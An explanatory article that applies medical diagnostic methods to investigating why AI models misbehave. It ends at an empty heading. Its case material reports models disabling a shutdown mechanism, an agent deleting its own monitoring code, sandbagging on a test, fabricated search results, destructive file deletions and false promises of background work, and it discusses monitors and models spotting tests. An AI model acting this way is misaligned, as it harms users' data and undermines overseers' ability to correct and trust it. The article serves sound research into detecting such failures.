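# Diagnosing the Root Causes of AI Model Misbehavior with Clinical Reasoning Methods

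## What it means to diagnose a misbehaving model

Diagnosing a misbehaving AI model means finding out why it did something wrong, in enough detail to choose a repair. Diagnosis starts once testers have established what the model does wrong, such as deleting the wrong files, and how often. The field is young and has no settled name, though some practitioners call it "model forensics". A few researchers have recently modeled it on medicine, where doctors have long had to infer hidden causes from outward signs.

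A developer might discover that its coding agent, a model that writes and runs software with little supervision, has deleted the code that monitors the agent's own actions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, considers two explanations. The deleted code would look the same under both. The agent may have been confused, perhaps while trying to make the software respond faster. In that case, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. Or the agent may have meant to escape oversight, in which case it will find a way around the filter, and the developer needs stronger and much more expensive measures.

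In the post's terms, a harmful act is a mistake if the system did not realize it was causing harm, and misalignment if the system knowingly violated the user's intent. People struggle to tell these apart. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), annotators read records of computer-using agents doing damage and judged, among other things, whether an agent's reasoning showed that it acted deliberately toward the harm or caused it by accident while pursuing a harmless goal. Their agreement score was 0.453, where 1 is perfect. The score pools four criteria, so agreement on intent alone could be higher or lower.

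There may not always be a definite answer to why a model misbehaved. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that many similar sets of beliefs can predict the same behavior, and that there may be no fact about which of them a system has. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses a less demanding definition, in which a motivation is any simple factor that helps explain what a model does across a variety of situations. This definition is workable because it replaces the question of whether the model meant to misbehave with whether it would do the same thing in different circumstances, which someone can test.

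The same post lists ten alarming behaviors that turned out to have more ordinary causes, such as confusion over conflicting instructions. Because the examples were chosen to make that point, they don't show how often the ordinary explanation is correct. They are still reason enough to guard against premature closure, the medical term for accepting an explanation before gathering the evidence that could overturn it.

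### Five places to look

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It computes which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next in a text, and it writes by repeating that step. Developers first set the weights through pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text and a training program adjusts the weights to reduce the error. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, uses the example of "to be or not to …". If the model confidently predicts "the", the adjustment makes "the" less likely and "be" more likely.

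Pretraining produces a fluent model that will also comply with harmful requests, so developers follow it with post-training. Much of post-training uses rewards. People or another program score the model's answers, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from one point in training.

In ordinary use, a model's weights stay fixed while its prompt varies. The prompt is all the text the model receives, including the user's request, the conversation so far, and often a system prompt containing developer instructions that the user does not see. As the model works, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called internal activations, which researchers with access to the model can record. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer or action. An agent is a model that software runs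 in a loop. The model requests an action, such as a web search, a tool carries it out, and the software adds the result to the prompt.

A cause can sit at any of five levels.

1. Serving software and tools. The software around the model decides how to pick each token from the model's predictions. Always taking the likeliest one often makes long replies repetitive, as CSET explains, and nobody has to retrain anything to fix that.
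2. Prompt and situation. The chatbot Grok at one point kept turning conversations to "white genocide" in South Africa. Someone had sabotaged its system prompt.
3. Training objective, or what the rewards favor. In April 2025 a change in post-training made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI withdrew the version and revised the objective.
4. Training data. A model for reading chest X-rays learned to predict disease from the watermark of the hospital that took the picture.
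5. Internal components, from whole layers down to single directions of activity. Jeong (2026), in *Model Medicine*, disturbed parts of a small Google model one at a time. In 8 of 24 trials it stopped completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and produced formatting marks instead.

These five options can overlap. Training shaped the internal components, so a fault in one of them normally originates in the objective or the data. A single incident can also have causes at more than one level. In July 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), explained why GPT-5.6 had deleted some users' files. It mostly happened when users had given the company's coding tool full access without a sandbox, a sealed-off area that limits the damage a program can do. The model would try to create a temporary folder by redefining HOME, the setting that records where a user's files are stored,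 and would then delete the real home folder by mistake. A sandbox would have contained the damage, and better training might have prevented the mistake, so either the missing sandbox or the training could be called the cause.

### Trigger, mechanism and origin

Diagnosis is difficult partly because "Why did the model do that?" can be a question about the trigger, the mechanism or the origin of the behavior. The trigger is the feature of the prompt or situation that sets off the behavior. The mechanism is the process inside the model that then produces it. The origin is the part of training that gave the model the tendency.

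A case involving Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, illustrates the trigger, mechanism and origin of a misbehavior. When its web search results contained fake defamatory material about Anthropic, the model made up search results of its own. This looked like deception that served Anthropic's interests. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* summarizes what Anthropic found when it investigated. The trigger was the planted text. The mechanism was that the model mistook this text for a prompt injection, an attack in which an outsider hides instructions in material the model will read. The origin was adversarial training, which had taught the model to ignore such attacks.

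The prompt and the training both seem to have contributed to this misbehavior. Without the planted text, the model would have had nothing to mistake for an attack, and without the adversarial training, it would presumably have reported what it found. A model's output depends on both its weights and its prompt, so almost any misbehavior has a trigger in the prompt and an origin in training, and finding one does not rule out the other. Choosing which to fix comes after diagnosis, and the choice matters because editing a prompt is far cheaper than retraining.

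Jeong measured how weights and prompts interact in a simulated economy where agents trade to survive. The open model Mistral 7B survived 95% of the time when its prompt cast it as a citizen and 15% of the time when cast as a merchant, while Claude Haiku did about equally well in any role. The formal test of the interaction, which compared four models across prompt languages, gives only modest evidence (p = 0.039), and Jeong treats the whole simulation as a source of hypotheses.

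A trigger can have more than one part. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that*, studied a model that was asked to polish a funding email and sometimes used it to warn investors about the company's surveillance work. They separate motivating factors, such as ethical concern, from enabling factors, such as an automated workflow in which no human would catch the problem. An enabling factor affects only whether the model acts on reasons it already has. A model can also have a fault that doesn't show until the trigger appears. *Alignment fine-tuning induces conditional misalignment* describes an attempt to detect such a fault from internal activity while the model's behavior still looked normal.

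In *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (July 2026), Zhang, Zhang and Sun propose a quick way to locate the source of misbehavior by varying the prompts, roles and rules. If the pattern persists, they suspect the "foundational" layer, which covers architecture, memory and what the model has learned to represent. If it shifts, they suspect the "modulation" layer, which shapes how those capacities are expressed in a given setting. They want this done before anyone intervenes, because a guardrail can make outputs compliant while leaving the underlying distortion in place. Neurologists likewise work out where a fault lies, which they call localization, before they work out what it is.

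The advice is sound and the test is easy to run, but the modulation layer includes both the role that a prompt assigns and the objectives of post-training. In the Opus 4.5 case, the planted text and the adversarial training would plausibly both belong to that layer, so Anthropic could not have used the test to decide whether to change the setting or retrain the model.

### The borrowing from medicine

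In March 2026, Jeong, who holds a medical degree and works in computer science, proposed the most ambitious version of the medical framing, an entire discipline with fifteen subfields. The argument for it is that engineers can build on the procedures medicine has spent centuries refining for complex systems whose insides are only partly observable. A physician cannot see a patient's liver, so she works from visible signs and reported symptoms to tests, compares the results with known conditions, treats, and watches the response. An engineer cannot directly see why a model invents a fact and has to proceed in much the same way.

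Jeong divides the examination of a model into five layers. Core diagnostics covers weights and activations, phenotype assessment covers behavior, and shell diagnostics covers the instructions, memory and tools around the model. Pathway diagnostics would trace how those surroundings change what the model does, and temporal dynamics would follow everything over time. These layers are kinds of examination, while the five levels are places where a cause can occur, and the two lists do not match one to one. None of Jeong's layers is devoted to training data or training objectives, for instance.

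Jeong acknowledges that most of this does not exist yet. Core diagnostics has a working tool, Neural MRI, which organizes existing techniques under names from brain scanning. Phenotype assessment has a written protocol that nobody has validated at scale. Jeong calls the other three layers conceptual. The evidence for Neural MRI consists of only four case studies on models of around three billion parameters, which are tiny by commercial standards. These studies rely heavily on one sentence about the capital of France.

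Jeong first classed Mistral's wild swings in the survival game as a disorder, but later withdrew the diagnosis as mistaken. The game was a stress test, and even a healthy heart may show an irregular rhythm on a treadmill. Jeong recorded this reversal in the first use of the paper's proposed standard case report. Researchers usually provoke model misbehavior in artificial tests, so the warning that such behavior may not indicate a disorder applies well beyond Mistral.

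*Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models* (Beekman, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, borrows less from medicine. It defines a symptom as a problem anyone can see from inputs and outputs, such as a summary that leaves out key people. A sign is a problem that only a probe can reveal. For example, an analysis of which words influenced the summary might show that the opening sentences dominate. Both are findings, meaning observations without an explanation. A failure pattern is a recurring combination of findings that suggests an explanation, in this case that the model relies on position in the text as a shortcut. Beekman calls the parallel with medicine "structural rather than mechanistic" and expects that failures will rarely have a single cause.

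The thesis also tried out a toolkit with eight practitioners. All of them began by establishing a baseline, and they cross-checked several kinds of evidence before trusting a conclusion. Difficulty interpreting a method's output often held them back. Eight people are too few to validate a framework, but their behavior suggests that practitioners already reason in roughly this way and need help with interpretation more than they need more tools.

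### Where the analogy strains

The oldest complaint is about anthropomorphism, or describing machines in human terms. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analyzed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that such terms are common and increasingly used in work on language models. They accept that the terms are often useful but argue that the assumptions behind them may narrow what researchers try. Critics are especially scornful of medical words. In *Just noise in the neurons*, von Csefalvay calls "hallucination" a category error because the word refers to conscious perception of things that are not there. *Anthropomorphization Cedes Ground to Artificial Intelligence & LLM Ballyhoo* (2025) mocks a world in which "programmers are doctors who heal sick programs". Six months later, Jeong proposed something close to this.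 Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* makes the most practical objection, that a regulator cannot learn what a system should do or how it could fail from a description of it as one that "sees".

These critics are writing about AI vocabulary in general. Jeong anticipates their objection and replies that the resemblance lies in the problem, without claiming that models are alive or conscious. Nicknaming one model "The Neurotic Poet" and another "The Delusional" in the same paper weakens that reply. Still, the objection applies more to the labels than to the procedures. A differential diagnosis is a list of competing causes that an investigator keeps open until tests distinguish between them, and it does not require the model to be a patient.

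A harder problem is that nobody knows what a healthy model looks like, whereas doctors have normal ranges for temperature and blood pressure. When Jeong scanned three models of similar size, one from Google spread its processing across all its layers and one from Meta did nearly everything in the first two. If we treated either as normal, the other would look ill. Jeong's solution is to compare a model with itself, for example before and after further training. This works for faults introduced by a change, but is little help with faults that were there from the start.

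Some faults arise because the training worked. If people reward flattery and the model learns to flatter, the developer asked for the wrong thing, and calling the model sick moves attention away from that decision. Tech Policy Press' *We need to talk about how we talk about AI* makes a related point about human-like language, which puts the automated system "in the driver's seat". Methods from other fields may suit these faults better than medical ones. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* reports that researchers at Oxford and the organization SaferAI applied safety methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to coding agents. Their analysis covers the model and the code reviewers, monitoring systems and company policies around it.

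The analogy also understates what investigators of models can do. Jeong points out that they can treat one copy of a model and leave an identical copy untreated, which is a cleaner comparison than any clinical trial. They can also resample, which means rerunning the failure many times from a chosen point in the transcript, if someone saved the transcript and the files.

Investigators can also change what came before the misbehavior and run the model again. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* summarizes work by Rajamanoharan and Nanda on models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving math problems, apparently to preserve themselves. The researchers made a counterfactual edit, which is a change to one feature of the prompt. When they stated that the shutdown instruction took priority over the math, the behavior disappeared.

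Researchers can also edit a model's earlier training and rerun it, which physicians cannot do with a patient's past. The open model family OLMo 2 comes with intermediate checkpoints, and a harmful behavior emerges during the stage of post-training in which the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* describes going back to the checkpoint before that stage, removing 30,000 suspect examples or swapping their labels, and running the stage again.

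Doctors can sometimes check a diagnosis with a biopsy or an autopsy, but people investigating a model's misbehavior usually have no comparable check. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper on six test environments in which models misbehaved, had none for why a model acted as it did, and relied instead on independent experiments pointing to the same cause.

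## What research on medical diagnostic error found

Doctors sometimes learn what a patient really had, so researchers can count wrong diagnoses and study how they happened. In the most widely used definition, published by the US National Academy of Medicine in 2015, a diagnostic error is a failure to explain a patient's health problem accurately and in time, or to communicate that explanation to the patient. A correct diagnosis therefore counts as an error if it comes too late or the patient is never told.

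Most estimates of the diagnostic error rate in ordinary care fall between about 4% and 10%. *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?* (Newman-Toker, 2025) reports rates of 5.2% in emergency departments, 6.3% in primary care and 7.2% among general medical inpatients. The inpatient figure covers only errors that caused harm. Some studies find higher rates. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) reports at least one diagnostic error in 15% of 347 patients on Swiss internal medicine wards, based on a review of their records.

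Errors matter most in dangerous diseases such as stroke, sepsis and lung cancer. Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, estimated that doctors miss or delay the diagnosis in 11.1% of such cases, and that misdiagnosis across all diseases kills or permanently disables 795,000 Americans a year. They reached the total by multiplying the number of new cases of each dangerous disease by error and harm rates from earlier studies, then scaling the result up to cover all diseases. They gave a plausible range of 598,000 to just over a million.

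Every way of finding errors misses some of them. Autopsies give the firmest answers, and *Diagnostic errors by medical students* (Braun, Zwaan and colleagues, 2017) cites a rate of major errors between 8.0% and 22.8%. But autopsies cover only some of the people who died, and those aren't chosen at random. Record review can cover everyone, but the reviewers have to judge whether the doctors should have known better. The two Swiss reviewers, working separately, both saw an error in only 18 of the 52 patients the team eventually counted as having one. Records also leave a lot out. At one pair of hospitals, a study that followed emergency patients forward in time found harmful diagnostic events at 18 times the rate that a chart review had found. Malpractice claims show that diagnostic errors cause more serious harm than any other type of medical error, but most errors never lead to a claim, so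 claims can't show how often diagnosis fails.

The measured error rate also depends on how a study defines error. Newman-Toker notes that cancer studies find error rates above 50% when they count short delays as errors and below 10% when they count only long ones. Anyone measuring how often investigators of model misbehavior are right will face a similar choice, such as whether to give credit for finding a behavior's trigger but not its origin.

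### What goes wrong in a diagnosis

*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) examined 100 errors through records and, where possible, interviews with the doctors. It sorted the contributing factors into three groups, which later studies still use. No-fault factors include a disease that shows itself in an unusual way. System-related factors include poor communication and inefficient procedures. Cognitive factors concern how the doctor gathered and interpreted the evidence.

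Only seven of the 100 cases were purely no-fault. System-related factors contributed to 65 of the other 93 and cognitive factors to 74, so 46 must have involved both. Those 93 cases averaged 5.9 contributing factors each. Premature closure was the most common single cause, while faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

These proportions may not hold for everyday errors, since the cases came from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports, and 90 of them involved an injury. The reviewers also knew the right diagnosis when they judged the doctors' reasoning, which makes an overlooked alternative seem more obvious. Still, the Swiss records look similar. In 40 of the 52 patients with errors, the doctors considered the correct diagnosis late or not at all, and in 26 they gave too much weight to another diagnosis.

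System-related and cognitive factors probably overlap at AI companies too. A team that misdiagnoses a model may have reasoned badly, but it may also have had no saved transcripts or not been told that the serving software changed the day before.

### Five named biases

Researchers have described nearly 40 cognitive biases, or systematic errors in judgment, in medicine. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* (Réa-Neto and Vieira, 2026) lists anchoring, confirmation bias, availability, search satisficing and premature closure among the most relevant. Base-rate neglect belongs with them because *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) reports that even medical experts consistently fail problems that require them to take a disease's prevalence into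 account. The mistakes in the right-hand column are hypothetical.

| Bias | In the clinic | In a model investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring: giving too much weight to the first information received | A scan suggests dementia, so the team is slow to test for the epilepsy that is causing the patient's decline. | The first incident report says "sabotage", and the investigator reads every later log with sabotage in mind. |
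| Confirmation bias: favoring evidence that fits the current explanation | A doctor who has blamed chest pain on anxiety explains away an abnormal heart tracing. | The investigator collects scheming passages from the chain of thought and ignores runs where the model did the same thing for harmless reasons. |
| Availability: overrating causes that are recent or memorable | A doctor who recently missed a brain hemorrhage suspects one in the next patient with a headache. | The last failure came from a tampered system prompt, so the team assumes this one did too. |
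| Search satisficing: ceasing to look after one discovery | A doctor spots one fracture on a hand X-ray and misses the second. | The team finds that a missing sandbox let the model delete files, and never asks whether training made it careless. |
| Base-rate neglect: ignoring how common something is | A doctor treats a positive test for a rare disease as near proof, though most such positives are false alarms. | A deception detector flags a transcript and the investigator believes it, though deception is so rare that most flags are wrong. |

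Anchoring and confirmation bias are easy to confuse because both leave a person attached to an early idea. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* argues that they need different remedies. Starting with several explanations may be enough to prevent anchoring, while confirmation bias calls for a deliberate search for evidence against the explanation a person favors.

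### An experiment on premature closure

Researchers had mostly inferred premature closure from its results, assuming that a doctor who settled on the wrong diagnosis had stopped too early. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, tried to observe it by timing people as they read. They reasoned that misleading information might cause errors by making people settle on an answer and skim the rest, which would speed up their reading. Or it might cause errors by leaving them torn between two diagnoses, which would slow their reading down.

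Fifty-eight fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates each diagnosed 12 written cases based on real patients. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the software recorded the time spent on each. Eight of each student's cases included a misleading feature, a striking detail that pointed toward a different disease. It appeared at the beginning of four cases and at the end of the other four. In a case of liver cirrhosis, for example, the patient had once had surgery for prostate cancer, and the graders attributed the answer "recurrent prostate cancer" to that detail.

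| Misleading feature | Accuracy (0 to 1) | Errors matching the feature (0 to 1) | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| At the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| At the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

The misleading feature lowered accuracy wherever it appeared. Students read significantly faster, by about 11%, only when it came at the beginning, which fits premature closure and counts against the idea that they were torn between two diagnoses. The experiment doesn't establish that an early feature leads to more wrong answers than a late one, because the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

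The instructions may have exaggerated the effect, because they told students to work as quickly as possible and that "the first impression is often correct". Al Essa and colleagues also acknowledge that confirmation bias could produce the same pattern, if students read on only to check an answer they had already chosen. They see premature closure as a result of confidence in an early wrong idea, not as a bias in itself. They think people are vulnerable to it when they don't know which findings distinguish similar diseases.

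Norman (2026) replied in the same journal, *Medical Education*, with *The stories the data can tell*. He praised the experiment but questioned whether it showed a bias. He argued that, to a student, the misleading feature is another fact about the patient, and a past prostate cancer does make a recurrence more likely. A computer program that calculated the probability of each disease from all the evidence would also shift toward the wrong answer, which Norman reports he confirmed by modeling the cirrhosis case with AI. The feature would mislead such a program equally whether it came early or late, and the students' accuracy differed little between the two positions.

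Norman's argument explains the wrong answers better than it explains the faster reading. Reading faster could also be reasonable, since someone with good grounds for confidence has less need to study the remaining pages. The experiment cannot distinguish a reasonable inference from a premature one. By Norman's argument, an alarming sentence in a model's chain of thought is real evidence and should raise an investigator's suspicion. That suspicion becomes a problem if the investigator then skims the rest of the transcript.

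### Biases or missing knowledge

Norman and others have long disagreed about what to teach doctors. Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, is the best-known advocate of debiasing, which means training people to catch their own biases. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) says debiasing requires doctors to know the common biases, notice when one is operating, and replace the intuitive answer with a rule, such as going back over the differential diagnosis before admitting a patient. *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning* (Corrao and Argano, 2022) calls for medical schools to teach debiasing and warns that the skill needs lifelong maintenance.

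Norman thinks there is little evidence that such teaching reduces errors. He also doubts that anyone can identify the biases reliably, because reviewers who looked for specific biases in the same cases failed to agree on which were present. He thinks doctors make errors mostly because they don't know enough about the patient's disease. A doctor who never thinks of the right diagnosis for this reason will appear to have stopped looking too soon.

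The study by Braun and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell premature closure from gaps in knowledge or skill. They gave 88 medical students eight computer-based cases each, logged which test results the students opened, and asked them to explain every diagnosis. The students got 304 of the 704 diagnoses wrong. The researchers attributed 24% of the errors to poor diagnostic skills, such as misreading an X-ray, 16% to missing knowledge, and only 10% to premature closure. More than half of the students who missed a case of chronic lung disease had skipped information they needed, often the lung function test. Someone who saw only the log might call that premature closure, but a student might also skip the test because they didn't know it was needed or didn't see that it mattered for this patient.

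Braun and colleagues suggest that Graber's team, with less information about how the doctors reasoned, may have mistaken gaps in knowledge for premature closure. That would help explain why Graber found so little faulty knowledge. But students know less than practicing doctors, which may also explain the difference. Braun's team also points out that premature closure seems to become more prominent with expertise, although it should decline if lack of knowledge caused it. Overconfidence may play a larger role among experts.

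The two sides predict different results from reminding doctors to consider alternative diagnoses. The reminder should help if bias is the main problem, but it should do little if doctors lack knowledge. In that case, they would benefit more from being told what the alternatives are.

### Trials of the remedies

Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, came close to testing these predictions directly. They randomly assigned 90 medical students to different instructions for diagnosing six simulated patients who were short of breath. Students with no special instructions were right 49% of the time. Students told to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered were right 53% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Students who were also given a list of 17 possible causes were right 75% of the time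 when the list included the correct diagnosis and 43% when it did not.

This mostly favors the knowledge side. Students who made their own lists included the correct diagnosis 69% of the time but chose it only 53% of the time, so they must sometimes have thought of the right answer and rejected it. The supplied lists also raised students' confidence by about 10 points on a scale from 10 to 100, whether or not the correct diagnosis was listed.

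Checklists have had mixed results elsewhere. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, describes two Canadian cardiology studies in which checklists improved accuracy and another study in which a symptom checklist did no better than usual care. *Diagnostic Errors* found no significant benefit from differential diagnosis checklists among trainees in oral and maxillofacial surgery (p = 0.56). The most realistic test, a randomized trial that Marx and colleagues cite, found that software suggesting possible diagnoses for emergency patients did not improve the quality of diagnosis.

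Telling people to slow down has not worked well either. The surgical trainees made about as many errors with 30 minutes as with 15 (p = 0.74). O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a checklist called SLOW, with questions about how sure doctors and students were, what the opposite answer would be, and what the worst case was. Participants who used it solved an average of 2.8 cases out of ten, compared with 3.1 without it (p = 0.49). Doctors who tried the tool in separate interviews liked it and felt it improved their thinking. However, the trial had only 76 of its planned 168 participants, because about three quarters of those who started gave no usable set of answers. The SLOW group also did not take significantly longer, so some may have clicked through the questions.

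Debiasing has had a few successes. In a randomized trial that Hartigan and colleagues describe, mental health professionals who had learned about biases made fewer errors on written cases of possible bipolar disorder in children. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* cites a study that was not fully randomized, in which final-year students did better after similar teaching. Both studies used cases written to provoke particular biases, which makes success easier than it would be on a ward. O'Sullivan and Schofield also used such cases but found no benefit.

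Structured reflection has somewhat better support. In this method, people go back over a case, compare the alternatives, and look for evidence against their first answer. *From Classroom to Clinic*, a review of orthopedic teaching, reports a study of 79 residents in which reflection reduced how often they accepted a misleading diagnosis from the referring doctor, from 25.9% to 17.6% (p = 0.003). When the referring doctor's diagnosis was correct, reflection raised accuracy from 49.1% to 62.0% (p = 0.021). In another experiment that Hartigan and colleagues summarize, deliberate reflection made residents more accurate on complex cases but made medical students less accurate. Reflection may help only people who already have enough knowledge to draw on, which again fits Norman's account.

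In a related practice, the diagnostic time-out, the team pauses at a set moment, such as a handover or an unexpected deterioration, and asks whether the diagnosis still fits. Réa-Neto and Vieira recommend these pauses but state that no controlled trial has shown them to improve diagnosis. The studies that found gains from reflection used written cases, so participants did not have other patients waiting.

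There is very little direct evidence that feedback improves diagnostic accuracy, though the idea has strong intuitive appeal. Hospital doctors who used a guided form to review their own patients' readmissions changed how they planned discharges, and readmissions fell, but this does not show that their diagnoses became more accurate. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* reports that an education program linking physicians with neurosurgeons cut diagnostic errors by 77%, though the program combined training with a standard questionnaire. In *The Misdiagnosis Tracker*, Mutlak, Saqer and colleagues (2025) had 65 students study 20 diagnostic errors, an exercise that teaches from other people's mistakes but gives students no feedback on their own.

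Some of the clearest improvements came from changing the tests and procedures doctors use. The diagnostic error rate for heart attacks is now only 1% to 2%, which Newman-Toker credits to new diagnostic tests, standard protocols for chest pain, and quality measures backed by regulation and money. A second independent reading of mammograms modestly increased the number of breast cancers detected, but second opinions on other images and tissue samples have had mixed results.

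### Which habits carry over to model investigations

No trial appears to have tested these habits on people investigating AI models, and the medical evidence comes mostly from students and trainees working on written cases. That evidence gives investigators reasons to prefer some habits over others, but it doesn't show how much any of them would help.

The most promising approach is probably to prepare a list of specific known causes for each kind of failure before an incident occurs. For a coding agent that deletes files, the list might include a misread path, a misleading tool message, an ambiguous instruction and training that rewarded speed over care. The evidence for a general reminder to "consider alternatives" is much weaker. Because the study of AI misbehavior is young, the list will often omit the true cause, and the students in Kämmer's study became more confident even when the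 right answer was missing. Investigators should therefore keep "none of these" as a possible answer.

Structured reflection is worth the time for people who have already investigated several failures. They would write down which findings contradict the leading explanation before accepting it. By analogy with the mammogram readers, there is also some support for having a second investigator examine the transcripts without knowing the first one's conclusion. Developing better tests and standard procedures has some support too, although heart attack doctors had the advantage of a well-understood disease.

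Learning the names of biases, slowing down and scheduling time-outs are plausible but unproven methods. They take little effort, and a team may find them helpful, but people can feel they are reasoning better when their answers haven't improved, as with the doctors who liked SLOW. If Norman is right, a new investigator would gain more from studying solved cases, especially from learning which findings distinguish causes that look alike.

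Feedback is harder to arrange, since investigators seldom learn for certain what caused a real failure. They could practice on model organisms, which are models that researchers have trained to have a known fault. Researchers could also use these models to run a trial in which they randomly assign investigators to work with or without a list of possible causes, place a misleading clue early or late in the case file, and score the answers against the known fault.

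## Recording and reproducing the failure

Investigators can't compare possible causes until they have a failure that other people can read, rerun and count. The first steps are the same whatever the cause turns out to be:

1. Write down the finding, without an explanation.
2. Save the evidence before anyone overwrites it.
3. Reproduce the behavior.
4. Measure how often it happens.
5. Repeat the measurement with a control prompt, which lacks the suspicious feature, and with a control model, which gets the same task.

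Saving comes early because a team can redo a poor measurement but can't recover a deleted log.

### How failures come to light

Some failures turn up in testing and others in complaints, but many users never complain, so OpenAI has tried to learn from their reactions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allowed it, for ones in which the user's mood got worse. The models then assessed whether ChatGPT had done something to cause that. OpenAI did not specify which faults to look for. Conversations with worsening moods were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

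One user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data, but didn't specify whether it should clear certain cells or remove whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that removed whole rows without making a backup. The problem became apparent only when the user ran the macro and reported losing all their data. A reviewer who saw only ChatGPT's answer could easily have approved it.

The method will miss failures that leave users content, such as flattery that encourages a bad decision. The judges noticed one possible romance scam because the user's messages asking someone for money sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". If violations are rare, most conversations in a group with twice the usual rate will still be false leads.

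False leads waste time when a person has to investigate each one. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) reports that at MagicSchool, which makes AI products for teachers and students, only 0.6% of the flags raised by AI judges were correct. Analysts would have had to read about 167 flags to find one real failure. The company began requiring several runs of a judge to agree before flagging anything, chose a judge model for each check, and softened the criteria. These changes raised the share of correct flags to 49%, and the judges still caught every case in a synthetic set of egregious failures. That set contains only failures someone thought to include, so the result is weak evidence that the judges would catch unfamiliar ones.

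Developers can also search stored transcripts for a kind of incident they already know about, as Anthropic did after its 2026 security-test incidents.

### Writing the finding

Medical teachers ask students to begin with a problem representation, a one-sentence summary of who the patient is, how the illness developed and what the main findings are. "A 60-year-old man with sudden pain and swelling in one knee" brings to mind gout, infection and injury. A doctor who instead hears "a man with another attack of gout" thinks only of gout and may not order the test that would reveal an infection.

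A summary of a model's failure can narrow the search in the same way. In another of Sheahan's cases, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times. After the user had waited for hours, ChatGPT admitted that it could not do the work. Sheahan reasonably classifies this as a breach of the Model Spec's rules on honesty, including the rule to "not lie". But "the model lied" is a poor start to a diagnosis because it assumes that the model knew its promises were false, and an investigator who accepts it will look for a motive to deceive.

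A neutral version would be "In a chat where it could not work between messages, the model promised to finish a task later and gave the user delivery times." This wording allows for deception but also for more ordinary causes. The system prompt may not have explained what the model could do. The model may have imitated the way human colleagues write, or training may have rewarded it for sounding reassuring.

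"Cheated", "sabotaged" and "sandbagged" have the same problem. Sandbagging means underperforming on purpose, and people usually use the word for a model that hides its abilities from its developers. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which DeepSeek R1 read documentation about what would happen if it scored too well. The model often took the documentation as an instruction to do badly, so it may have been trying to obey.

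The evidence for neutral summaries, like that for the other habits borrowed from medicine, comes from experiments with medical cases. In one, students read faster after an early misleading detail.

### What to save

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the transcript and snapshots of the file system as the minimum to record. Measuring how often the failure occurs under the original conditions requires more than these.

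| What to save | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Full transcript, with any chain of thought and every tool request | It lets investigators restart the run from any point. |
| System prompt | The developer may change it the next day. |
| Exact model version | A company can update a model without changing its public name. |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | Temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely token, so a different setting can make a rare behavior vanish or become common. |
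| File system, before the run and at the failure | An agent that deleted a file will not face the same situation once the file is gone. |
| Tool outputs | The same web search may return different results tomorrow. |
| Versions of the tools, permissions and time limits | The agent may have failed only because a limit cut it off. |

Even a complete record may not allow an exact replay if the agent used live outside services. A website may have changed since, and repeating a purchase or resending an email could repeat the harm. Saved tool outputs help only while the rerun makes the same requests as the original. Because the software picks tokens partly by chance, the model may make a slightly different search in the rerun, one that has no saved result.

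One solution proposed in the post is to have a language model simulate the missing results. This keeps the run going, but the model under investigation may behave differently if it notices that the results are fake.

*Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes software that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. When AISI used this software to run tasks drawn from its own staff's use of Claude Code, the Claude models it tested could not reliably distinguish the simulation from real use. But when asked, they could still reliably tell AISI's alignment tests from ordinary work, apparently because of the tasks themselves. Replaying a real incident should reduce this problem, since nobody had to invent the task.

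### How many reruns a rate needs

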